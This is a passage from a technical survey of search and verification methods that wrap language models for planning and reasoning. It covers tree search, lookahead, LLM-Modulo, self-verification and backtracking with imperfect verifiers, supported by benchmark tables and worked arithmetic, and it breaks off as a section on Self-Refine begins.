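On 100 of the harder puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain of thought and 74% with a tree that kept the best five partial solutions at each level. About 60% of the chains of thought had failed by the end of the first equation. A tree that kept only one partial solution at each level, and so could not return to a rejected branch, solved 45%. Writing several candidate equations, scoring them and taking the best therefore accounted for 41 of the 70 points gained, and keeping more branches open added the other 29. The scores themselves are mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 predates reasoning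 models.

Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for small crosswords, which raised the share of correct words from about 16% with chain of thought to 60%. Without backtracking, the share was only 20%. GPT-4's judgements sometimes hurt the search. The model rejected the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling, and a search that ignored its "impossible" labels found solutions to three puzzles that the normal search had missed.

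### Simulated futures and merged branches

In Tree of Thoughts, a partial solution keeps the score it first receives. Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, revises its estimates as it sees what follows from each step. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, applied it to language models under the name RAP, for Reasoning via Planning. One prompt makes the model propose actions, and another makes it predict the state that each action leads to. RAP repeats four phases:

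1. Starting at the root, the wrapper follows the tree down to a node with no branches yet. At each node s it takes the action a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + w√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)). Q is the estimated future reward, N(s) counts visits to the node, N(s, a) counts visits to the branch, and w sets how much the search explores.
2. The model proposes several actions from that node and predicts their results.
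3. The wrapper simulates a future from there, taking the action with the best immediate reward each time until the plan ends.
4. It uses the rewards along the path to update Q for every action on it.

Suppose w = 1 and the search has visited a node ten times. It took action A eight times, with an estimate of 0.6, and action B twice, with an estimate of 0.4. The formula gives A a value of 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and B a value of 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the search tries B next. As the search visits B more often, B's bonus shrinks, and further visits depend more on its estimate.

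Hao and colleagues tested LLaMA-33B on Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. The table gives success rates by the minimum number of actions needed to solve each problem.

| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, pass@10 | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
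| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Ten ordinary samples barely helped, so repeated attempts alone do not explain RAP's success. But the wrapper also supplied domain knowledge. At each state, a program listed the legal actions, and the reward was based on how many of the goal's conditions held, with a very large bonus once all of them did. A search over legal moves with this kind of reward is already a simple planner. The model predicted each action's effect, and the probability it assigned to each action served as a second reward. Hao and colleagues found this second reward essential for making plans, so the model did guide the search. On the full set of Blocksworld problems, Llama-2 70B solved 51% with RAP and 5% with chain of thought when the examples in the prompt did not match the length of the problem. RAP solved 9% of the 12-action problems.

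Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) uses the same kind of search for agents that act in an environment, such as a website or a program's test suite. It replaces imagined results with real observations, and after a failed attempt the model writes a reflection that it can read in later attempts. The environment has to let the agent return to an earlier state, which is easy with a test suite but impossible once the agent has sent an email.

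Graph of Thoughts allows a new thought to have several parents, so the search can combine branches that each solve part of the problem. A tree search can't do this, because every partial solution extends a single earlier one. To sort a long list, for example, the wrapper splits it into short lists, has the model sort each one, and then has it merge the sorted lists in pairs. Merging works when the parts are independent. They aren't independent in the Blocksworld problem described earlier, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A plan for each half of the goal is easy to find, but neither plan can follow the other, because each one covers a block that the other has to move.

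### How accurate the verifier has to be

All of these methods rely on something to score partial solutions. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) examines how good that scorer has to be. The paper divides a system into a generator that proposes steps, a discriminator that scores them (called a verifier above) and a planning method that decides what to do with the scores. The generator, always CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird test sets and short Python programs for GSM8K.

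The study compared three planning methods. Re-ranking selects the best of five complete programs (best-of-N selection). Iterative correction revises a program over several rounds. Tree search builds a program one clause or line at a time. After each new step, the generator completes the partial program in several ways, and the step's score is the highest score among those completions.

First, they simulated verifiers of different quality. A program with access to the correct answer computed a score s between 0 and 1, then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. With τ at 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than the other two methods. At 0.9 its accuracy rose sharply and it began to beat them. This result is the basis for the paper's rule that advanced planning methods need a verifier with at least 90% accuracy.

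Tree search is more sensitive to the verifier's accuracy than re-ranking, which makes one choice among finished programs. Tree search uses the verifier's scores to choose between partial solutions, and an early mistake can remove every correct program below that branch. If the search depends on five such choices and each is right 90% of the time, it keeps the correct branch only 59% of the time.

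The experimenters then tested real verifiers by asking a model whether a program was correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. GPT-3.5 scored a correct program above a wrong one 67% of the time on Spider, 64% on Bird and 72% on GSM8K. When it was also given the result of running the program, these figures rose to 90%, 89% and 77%. The table shows the whole system's results in percent.

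| Verifier and method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one greedy answer | 62.3 | 16.0 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3.5, re-ranking | 58.3 | 18.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5, tree search | 56.2 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with program results, re-ranking | 67.0 | 22.3 | 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5 with program results, tree search | 66.0 | 22.7 | 51.0 |
| Perfect, re-ranking | 71.0 | 27.0 | 64.1 |
| Perfect, tree search | 76.2 | 29.3 | 73.0 |

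Tree search ran on only 100 of the 500 GSM8K problems because it was slow. It beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin only on Spider with the perfect verifier. Running the programs helped much more than changing the planning method did.

On Spider, GPT-3.5 reached the 90% threshold when given program results, but tree search still did not perform best. One likely reason is that the simulated errors were random, whereas a real verifier may misjudge the same kind of program every time. A search for high scores will tend to find such programs. With the best verifiers, tree search failed in 61 cases where re-ranking succeeded. In 35 of these, the verifier had scored a wrong program too highly, and in the other 26, the search stopped before it found a correct one.

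Even a perfect verifier of finished programs can leave tree search without guidance. On Bird, the perfect verifier scored every early step zero until some completion was correct, so the search had only tied scores to choose from.

Chen, White and colleagues conclude that language models were not yet accurate enough for these methods. But they left GPT-4-Turbo out of the full tests because of its price, although it already ranked GSM8K programs correctly 94% of the time.

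A later study varied the generator as well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, ran Tree of Thoughts with open models on the Game of 24 and on Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which the solver works out which speakers always lie. Their results, in percent, were:

| Model that proposes steps | Model that scores them | Game of 24 | Knights and Knaves |
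|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | none (chain of thought) | 1.6 | 17.7 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.3 | 20.5 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 1.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 70B | none (chain of thought) | 10.4 | 40.4 |
| Llama 70B | Gemma 2B | 10.8 | not tested |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 33.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 33.8 | 52.0 |

The paper concludes that the generator matters more than the verifier. Yao and colleagues had seen the same tendency in the Game of 24, where GPT-4 proposing steps and GPT-3.5 scoring them solved 64% of puzzles, while the reverse solved 31%. Still, replacing the 2B scorer with an 8B one tripled the 70B generator's score. The 70B scorer added almost nothing more because it was hardly better at scoring than the 8B one. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Tree search needs both good candidate steps and a verifier that can recognise them, and the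 worse of the two limits the result.

The studies also used different baselines. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* compares tree search with the average single answer, so it does not show whether tree search would beat re-ranking. Re-ranking has fewer correct answers to choose from in the Game of 24, where a single chain of thought rarely succeeds, than on Spider, where one greedy answer is right 62% of the time.

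### Why a plausible step can mislead the search

A score can describe a partial solution correctly and still be a bad guide to the next action. In the Blocksworld problem above, C starts on A and B is on the table. Suppose the score counts how many of the two goal conditions hold, as one of RAP's rewards does. Picking up B and stacking it on C satisfies one condition in two actions, while the correct plan begins by putting C on the table, which satisfies neither. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial plan therefore buries A under the other two blocks, and the only legal move from there lowers the score. Looking two actions ahead would still favour the wrong plan, but looking six ahead would show that the correct plan satisfies both conditions.

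Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that ordinary step-by-step reasoning has this weakness because it chooses each step by how good it looks at the time. Beam search, which keeps the B partial solutions with the highest total scores so far, has the same weakness. Their proof uses a problem with B + 1 wrong first steps that each score 1 and one correct first step that scores 0. The wrong steps fill the beam, so the search drops the correct one before its reward appears. A wider beam still fails on a problem with more wrong steps, but looking one step further ahead reveals the reward.

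Wang and colleagues also prove a similar limit for lookahead. If the rewards lie just beyond a lookahead of k steps, the loss over H steps can be as large as (H − 1)/(k + 1), rounded down, times the largest single reward. With H = 13 and k = 2, the search can miss four rewards of that size. These worst cases assume that the score contains no information about the future. With a score that correctly estimated the chance of eventual success, the search would choose the right step without any lookahead.

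The main experiments used questions that an agent answers by walking through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link is a relation such as "born in". The agent received a part of the graph that was guaranteed to contain a route to the answer, and it could see where each move would lead. The experiments also identified traps, first moves that score well but put the answer out of reach or much further away. The greedy strategy took the best-scoring move each time, beam search kept eight partial routes, and simple lookahead simulated two moves. The fourth method, FLARE, used Monte Carlo tree search to simulate 16 futures of up to three moves each. It had a language model compare whole routes, made one move and then planned again.

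| Strategy | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

When the experimenters forced a correct first move, the strategies performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. This is good evidence that the first move caused most of the difference. However, the trap rates may cover only questions with a suitable trap, or many traps may only have made the route longer. With Llama 3.1 8B, beam search answered 51% to 83% of questions correctly, depending on the test set and the agent software, which would be impossible if it chose a fatal trap 72% of the time across all questions.

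On CWQ, the hardest set of questions, average accuracy across four models and two kinds of agent was 59.8% for greedy choice, 63.3% for beam search, 66.5% for simple lookahead and 71.8% for FLARE. For earlier tree methods on CWQ, Wang and colleagues list 64.3% for Tree of Thoughts, 68.2% for RAP and 70.3% for LATS.

The wrapper had access to the true result of every move in these tests, so lookahead was more reliable than if the model had to predict the results. Even so, about 70% of first errors remained fatal under FLARE. The remaining failures came more often from looping or stopping too soon than from a bad first move.

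ALFWorld's household tasks are a less controlled test. With GPT-4o-mini, a standard step-by-step agent completed 61.3% of tasks, beam search raised this to 66.7%, and a tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%. FLARE, which replanned after each action, reached 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting scored 77.4%, so training may provide much of the same benefit without an outside search.

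### Search against resampling at equal cost

A tree search calls the model many times, so a fair comparison gives repeated sampling the same amount of computation. In Yao and colleagues' comparison on the Game of 24, tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle and solved 74% of puzzles. Sampling a hundred chains of thought took about 6,700 tokens per puzzle, and at least one chain was correct on 49% of puzzles. The 49% figure favors sampling because it assumes that the correct chain is always identified.

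Tree search saved so much computation because bad equations could be dropped before they were completed. If one proposed step in five is correct and the verifier never makes a mistake, finding three correct steps one at a time takes 15 proposals on average. Generating complete three-step solutions until one is correct would take an average of 125 attempts, or 375 steps.

Tree search has a small or uncertain advantage on ordinary mathematics. With LLaMA-33B on GSM8K, RAP scored 48.6% after ten iterations, and a majority vote over ten chains of thought scored 46.8%. Combining the answers from all of RAP's iterations raised its score to 51.6%. But an iteration uses many more tokens than a chain, because the model proposes several subquestions and answers each several times. With equal numbers of tokens, majority voting might well have scored higher.

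Chen, White and colleagues also matched the number of samples per step rather than the total compute. On Bird, with GPT-3.5 and program results, tree search took 263 seconds per question and re-ranking 18. In 263 seconds, re-ranking could have considered about 70 programs instead of five. But the verifier would also have had more chances to choose a wrong one, so the extra time might not have helped much.

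Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against total tokens. Beam search and simple lookahead soon stopped improving, while FLARE kept improving and was more accurate at similar token counts. This supports lookahead over wider searches that rely on step scores. It is weaker evidence for lookahead over resampling, because the comparison did not include a vote over many complete routes.

Many recent systems guide the search with a process reward model, a scorer trained to rate intermediate steps. Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, found that using such scorers can be worse than random sampling on hard problems. They selected MATH500 problems that a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning could not solve in 16 attempts. Random sampling from the original model solved 2.7% of these problems, compared with 1.7% using either a standard process reward model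 or a scorer trained on pairs of solutions. They argue that these scorers penalise correct but unusual solutions that look unconvincing early on.

Their own verifier scored 6.9%. They trained it on solutions that branch partway through, so that a partial solution's score would match the sum of the scores on the branches leaving it. The verifier thus learns something like lookahead during training. On all of MATH500, choosing among 16 answers with this verifier gave 74.6%, compared with 74.7% for the reinforcement-trained model. Because the verifier was choosing among finished answers, this result supports the verifier more than it supports tree search.

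Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, review the field and report gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. A search uses far more compute than a single greedy answer, so these gains do not show that a tree is the best use of the extra compute. They call for a standard way to report compute, because figures from different papers are hard to compare. Some researchers are trying to reduce compute by branching less often. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) did this for RAP with Claude models and used fewer tokens, but its Blocksworld test had only ten problems.

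### How much the breakdown contributes

In the Game of 24, a person decided that a solution is three equations, had the model list the remaining numbers after each one, and wrote examples of how to judge those numbers. These choices supply a large part of the method for solving the puzzle. The puzzle is also small enough for a program to solve by trying everything. There are 24 ways to order four numbers and 64 ways to choose the operations between them, which gives 1,536 combinations before adding brackets. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* used such a program to list all the solutions.

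The gains were much smaller when problems were broken into steps in a more general way. On GSM8K, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write several solution strategies, vote for one, write several solutions based on it and vote again. This raised accuracy from 86% with chain of thought to 90%, though there was less room to improve than in the Game of 24, so the comparison is not exact. Chen, White and colleagues also saw little gain from trees in which each step was a line of code or a clause of a query.

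A model also needs to propose useful steps, even when it has a good breakdown of the problem. Llama 8B received the same three-equation structure as Llama 70B but solved fewer than 2% of the Game of 24 puzzles, because too few of its proposed steps could lead to a solution. FLARE measures the model's contribution more directly. In the standard version, the language model narrows the possible moves to at most eight before the search begins, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 74.9% on three sets of questions with about 21,000 tokens each. Without the model's selection, the search needed about 61,000 tokens to do equally well.

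## Checking steps and backtracking

Tree search saves computation by dropping bad branches before they are complete. A wrapper that holds only one partial solution can save computation in much the same way. It checks each new step, keeps the step if it is right, and otherwise goes back and has the model try again.

### The arithmetic of checking each step

Suppose a solution has L steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. A complete attempt succeeds with probability p^L, so a wrapper that checks only complete attempts needs p^(−L) attempts on average. If a perfect verifier checks every step, the wrapper has to repeat only the step that went wrong. Each step then takes 1/p tries on average, so the whole solution takes an average of L/p step tries.

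If each step is correct with probability p = 0.99 and a solution has L = 1,000 steps, retrying the whole solution until every step is correct takes about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. Checking each step and retrying only the wrong ones takes about 1,010 steps. A wrapper that stopped each attempt at its first error but restarted from the beginning would still need about 2.3 million. Stopping early therefore reduces the number of steps about tenfold, and keeping the correct steps reduces it by a further factor of about 2,300.

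Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, consider an extreme case in which a generator writes D binary digits at random and only a string of zeros is correct. They prove that checking only complete strings takes an average of 2^D × D calls to the generator, while checking each digit takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

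This arithmetic assumes that the verifier detects every error immediately. If it checks every m steps instead, the wrapper has to redo the whole block after an error and needs L × p^(−m) steps in total. In the example above, checking every 100 steps raises the total to about 2,700, and checking every 500 steps raises it to about 152,000.

Retries also have to be independent of the failed try. Suppose the model makes an error on 1% of steps and would repeat one in ten of those errors on every retry. The chance of avoiding such errors for 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the wrapper would get stuck in 63% of runs.

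Finally, p has to be above zero at every step, because a step that the model never gets right blocks the solution. If p varies between steps, the expected total number of tries is the sum of 1/p over all the steps. A single step that the model gets right once in 1,000 tries doubles that total.

A perfect verifier must also reject legal steps that make the puzzle impossible to finish, as some moves in Checkers Jumping do. Botta and colleagues therefore define a perfect step verifier as one that accepts a partial solution exactly when some continuation completes it. Such a verifier in effect does the planning, because a program could find a solution without guidance from a language model by trying every possible next token at each step until the verifier accepted one.

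For some problems, a verifier that judges partial solutions would be as hard to build as a solver. One of Botta and colleagues' proofs uses the knapsack problem, in which the solver must choose numbers from a list that add up to a target. The verifier can check a finished choice by adding up the numbers, but to judge a partial choice it has to determine whether the remaining numbers can make up the difference, which is the original problem again. The arithmetic fits the execution of a known plan better, because the verifier only has to compare each step with the plan.

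### LLM-Modulo

The best-known planning system with an outside verifier is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. It works in a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, for instance whether every action is legal or a trip stays within its budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and they can be language models themselves.
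3. If a hard critic objects, a controller turns the objections into a new prompt. The prompt may just ask for another try, or it may name the first error, list all the errors or suggest a repair.
4. The model proposes another plan. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts or the rounds run out.

In Blocksworld, the hard critic is VAL, a program that checks a plan against a formal description of the actions. With VAL's feedback, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds, and to 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages. In a separate test in the paper, GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems. On a travel-planning benchmark where the best earlier method with GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time, the loop raised performance about sixfold within ten rounds.

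VAL checks a complete plan, and the model then writes a new one. The model may change steps that were already correct, so the L/p formula does not apply directly.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the guarantee of correctness comes from the verifier, since the model only guesses. The verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong plan, so every plan the system returns is correct. Whether the system returns one depends on the model's guesses. The guarantee covers only what the formal description contains, and people have to write or approve that description once for each domain. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planning program, where one exists, can be orders of magnitude more efficient. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati also warns that when a person who knows the answer keeps prompting the model with hints, success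 does not show that the model can plan.

### How much the guesses contain

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested which components of this kind of loop mattered. They gave GPT-4 100 problems from each of four domains. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names of the actions and objects disguised. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with up to 15 rounds of feedback.

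| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh samples, program picks a correct one | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh samples, program picks a correct one | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

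Fresh samples without feedback did about as well as the loop in three of the domains. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. They play down an exception, Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the result for 25 fresh samples. The model could evidently use specific feedback on a familiar planning task.

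The same results support a more favourable view of the model. A verifier that only accepts or rejects adds little information in each round. If a six-step problem had three legal moves at every step and only one correct sequence, 15 random guesses would find it about 2% of the time. A model that finds a correct plan in a few tries must already have most of it, or at least a strong tendency towards it.

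Mystery Blocksworld strengthens this argument. Its problems have the same logic and verifier as ordinary Blocksworld, yet the LLM-Modulo loop solved only about 10% of them, so the difference must come from the quality of the model's guesses. Kambhampati and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model retrieves plans similar to ones it has seen. Even if it does, the plan would still have come from the model.

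### Models that check their own plans

Many problems are easier to check than to solve, so a model might recognise errors in a plan even if it could not have produced a correct one the first time. Stechly and colleagues object that this argument applies to algorithms. If a model mostly retrieves something similar from its training, they say, the problem's difficulty should make little difference.

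In one experiment, self-checking made GPT-4 worse in three domains and better in Blocksworld. The graph-colouring score fell from 16% to 2% because GPT-4, acting as verifier, rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and the loop then went on to worse ones. GPT-4's verdicts on colourings were right 72% of the time, but only because most of the colourings it saw were wrong. In Blocksworld, it rejected 15% of valid plans and accepted 19% of invalid ones.

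GPT-4's explanations were also unreliable. It reported errors involving links that were not in the network. When Stechly and colleagues showed it expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct.

Valmeekam and colleagues had earlier reported a much higher rate of false acceptance in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). The verifier accepted 38 of 45 invalid Blocksworld plans (84%) and judged 61 of 100 plans correctly overall. But this test counted only the final plan from each run, and a run normally ended when the verifier accepted a plan. The test therefore left out invalid plans that the verifier had correctly rejected earlier in the run, which probably explains much of the gap between 84% and 19%.

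These results come from models that predate long reasoning, and later work is more optimistic. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) presents self-checking as a way to improve planning. The model checks a plan through a chain of thought, then judges it correct, wrong or short of the goal. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training made even small models much better at judging their own solutions, and that they could apply the skill to another model's solutions. This improvement required changing the models' weights, which a wrapper cannot do.

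Some errors are hard for any verifier to detect. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) trained small transformers to check their steps, which usually raised accuracy. In its multiplication task, though, checking a position meant recalculating every earlier step, because a wrong running total looks like any other number. By contrast, a Sudoku grid that repeats a digit within a row is visibly wrong.

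### Finding an error and fixing it

To backtrack, a wrapper must identify the step to return to. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding an error separately from correcting it. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks and marked the first mistake in each. People did the marking for four of the tasks and almost always agreed. A program did most of the marking for the fifth, which involves closing brackets in the right order.

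For the repair test, the wrapper deleted the marked step, sampled up to eight replacements to find one that differed from the original, and had PaLM 2 continue from there. As a control, it did the same at a random step. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns cover only chains that led to a wrong answer before the repair.

| Task | GPT-4 finds the first mistake | Repaired from the true location | Repaired from a random location |
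|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44 | 24 | 12 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 65 | 44 | 20 |
| Logical deduction | 68 | 37 | 22 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 43 | 18 | 11 |
| Closing brackets | 44 | 18 | 5 |

GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding mistakes, with an average accuracy of 53% when asked about each step in turn. Giving the models the true location of a mistake roughly doubled how often they fixed it on most tasks, so finding the location is clearly a bottleneck. The title's claim that models can correct their errors overstates the results, since at least 56% of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. However, the wrapper backtracked only once, so any later mistake remained.

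Backtracking can also make correct answers wrong. This happened to up to 11% of correct answers even when the procedure was given the true location of a mistake in the reasoning. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled-objects task, backtracking would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. In tests with simulated verifiers, backtracking corrected more answers than it spoiled on most tasks once the verifier located the mistaken step about 60% to 70% of the time.

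Checking every step also creates more chances for false alarms. A verifier that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps will flag at least one step in about a third of correct 20-step solutions. For this reason, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) scores verifiers by the harmonic mean of how often they pass an error-free solution and how often they identify the exact first error in a faulty one. A verifier with rates of 90% and 50% scores 64%, and one that never flags a step scores zero.

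Finding errors remains difficult. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate mistakes in mathematics even when they can see a correct solution. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) studied the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B on problems from the 2026 AIME competition. The most common self-monitoring failure was continuing from a false premise without correcting it, which almost always ruined the solution. A panel of models identified these failures, so the counts may miss errors that models tend to overlook.

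### Verifiers that make mistakes

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what happens when a fallible verifier chooses among complete answers. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the wrapper draws N samples and submits a random accepted one, then

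P(correct answer submitted) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the chance that an accepted answer is correct, and more sampling does not change it. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The results below use p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Samples | At least one is correct | The submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
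| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% |

The ceiling is lower on harder problems. If only 2% of samples are correct, the same verifier gives a ceiling of 16%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests, then checked them against a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For some weak models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could make these models as accurate as that single attempt.

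In the same study, when submitting a faulty program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation. Problems that need many attempts are usually hard, and a program that finally passes is then more likely to have passed by luck. When the penalty for a faulty program exceeds the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

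Iyengar also confirms that wrong programs from more capable models pass the standard tests more often, with rates rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the previous pattern, but stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% of its passing programs are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 88%.

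Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and replacing a single verdict with a majority vote over nine calls barely changed the final success rate. On the science questions of GPQA, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the majority vote raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 samples to choose from.

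In a long chain of steps, missed errors do far more damage than false alarms. In the 1,000-step example with p = 0.99, the solution is correct only 36% of the time if the verifier misses one wrong step in ten, and 90% of the time if it misses one in a hundred. If the verifier catches every error but rejects a fifth of the correct steps, the wrapper still succeeds, but it needs about 1,260 step attempts instead of 1,010. False alarms matter more when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on software repair, filtering a single attempt through a model's verdict lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

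### Backtracking with a noisy verifier

Many step verifiers return a score instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. The ideal score is the chance that the model would finish successfully from the current point. A sampler can multiply the model's probability for each possible next token by the score of the text with that token added, then choose a token in proportion to the result. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in a learned score can add up over a long output.

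In one of their examples, a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and an output is acceptable if it contains no c. A correct score is the same whether the last letter is a or b. Suppose the learned score is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. The sampler then chooses a 52.4% of the time. In 10,000 letters, it writes about 240 more a's than the correct average of 5,000, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. Every output is still acceptable, but the sampler almost never produces typical ones, in which about half the letters are a.

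In another example, the score always comes one step late, so it shows whether the previous token was a good choice but cannot help choose the next one. A sampler that only moves forward cannot use this information and does no better than the model alone.

Their algorithm, VGB, can backtrack. At each step, it either adds a token, with a weight equal to the model's probability times the new partial output's score, or deletes the last token, with a weight equal to the current score. If a partial output's score is too high, VGB moves to it too often but also backtracks from it too often, and the two effects cancel. As long as every score is within a fixed factor of its true value and the final check is exact, the errors do not grow with output length.

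For an output of H steps, guaranteeing this protection takes on the order of H³ operations, or H² with a refinement. At 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, H² is a million, compared with 1,010 step attempts under a perfect verifier. In most of the paper's experiments, VGB matched the desired distribution better than forward-only sampling but used more computation. It was faster on a task designed so that useful scores arrived late.

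Botta and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which erases a fixed number of tokens whenever a trained verifier rejects the output. They trained a small model to complete strings of brackets. When they restarted it at points where it had previously made a mistake, it succeeded 33% of the time. Erasing one token before restarting raised this only to 37%, but erasing eight raised it to 79%. The text just before an error was often unusual for the model, so a retry from the same place was likely to fail again.

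CodeLlama then wrote test cases for a simple Python function. With a trained verifier and up to four backtracks, 71.4% of the requested tests were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for ordinary sampling. A verifier that gave random scores reached only 66.3%, so the improvement came from using the trained verifier's scores to decide when to backtrack.

### Errors that stepwise voting cannot undo

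Without an outside verifier, stepwise voting fails at the difficult steps that Pushkin and Abbé found in Checkers Jumping. When the vote picks a wrong move, the next call receives only the resulting position and continues from it as if it were correct. They call this a "no-recovery bottleneck".

The LEAD method uses the fact that a model may get a difficult step right if it starts a little earlier. The model first predicts the next step several times, and if all the predictions agree, the wrapper accepts that step. If they differ, the model writes eight steps ahead from the current position and from the one before it. The wrapper discards any continuation that contradicts a step it has already accepted. Each remaining continuation counts as a vote on the disputed step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

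The table gives the percentage of Checkers Jumping puzzles that o4-mini solved. With 13 checkers of each colour, the solution takes 195 moves.

| Method | 11 checkers | 12 checkers | 13 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| One call per step, with voting | 76 | 16 | 0 |
| LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 |

With 13 checkers, success fell to 28% when the continuations were just long enough to reach the disputed step, and to zero when they all started from the current position. Combining different starting points therefore mattered most. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for stepwise voting. The prompt contained the full strategy, so LEAD improved how well the model executed it.

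LEAD cannot correct a mistake if all the first predictions agree on it. This became a problem for GPT-5.2 on puzzles with 17 checkers, and Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first predictions to 70. The model then solved 80% of the puzzles, using about 44 million tokens per puzzle.

An outside verifier would require much less of the model, because the correct answer would only have to appear eventually. If o4-mini got a difficult step right one time in ten, it would need ten tries on average with a perfect verifier. Many of o4-mini's errors left the board one checker short, and a program could catch those by counting the cells.

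## Self-feedback and revision

A program can catch a faulty board by counting the checkers, but many tasks have no program that can check the answer. A wrapper can instead prompt the model to criticise its own answer and then improve it. This is harder for the model than accepting or rejecting a plan, because the criticism also has to guide the revision.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one model in three roles:

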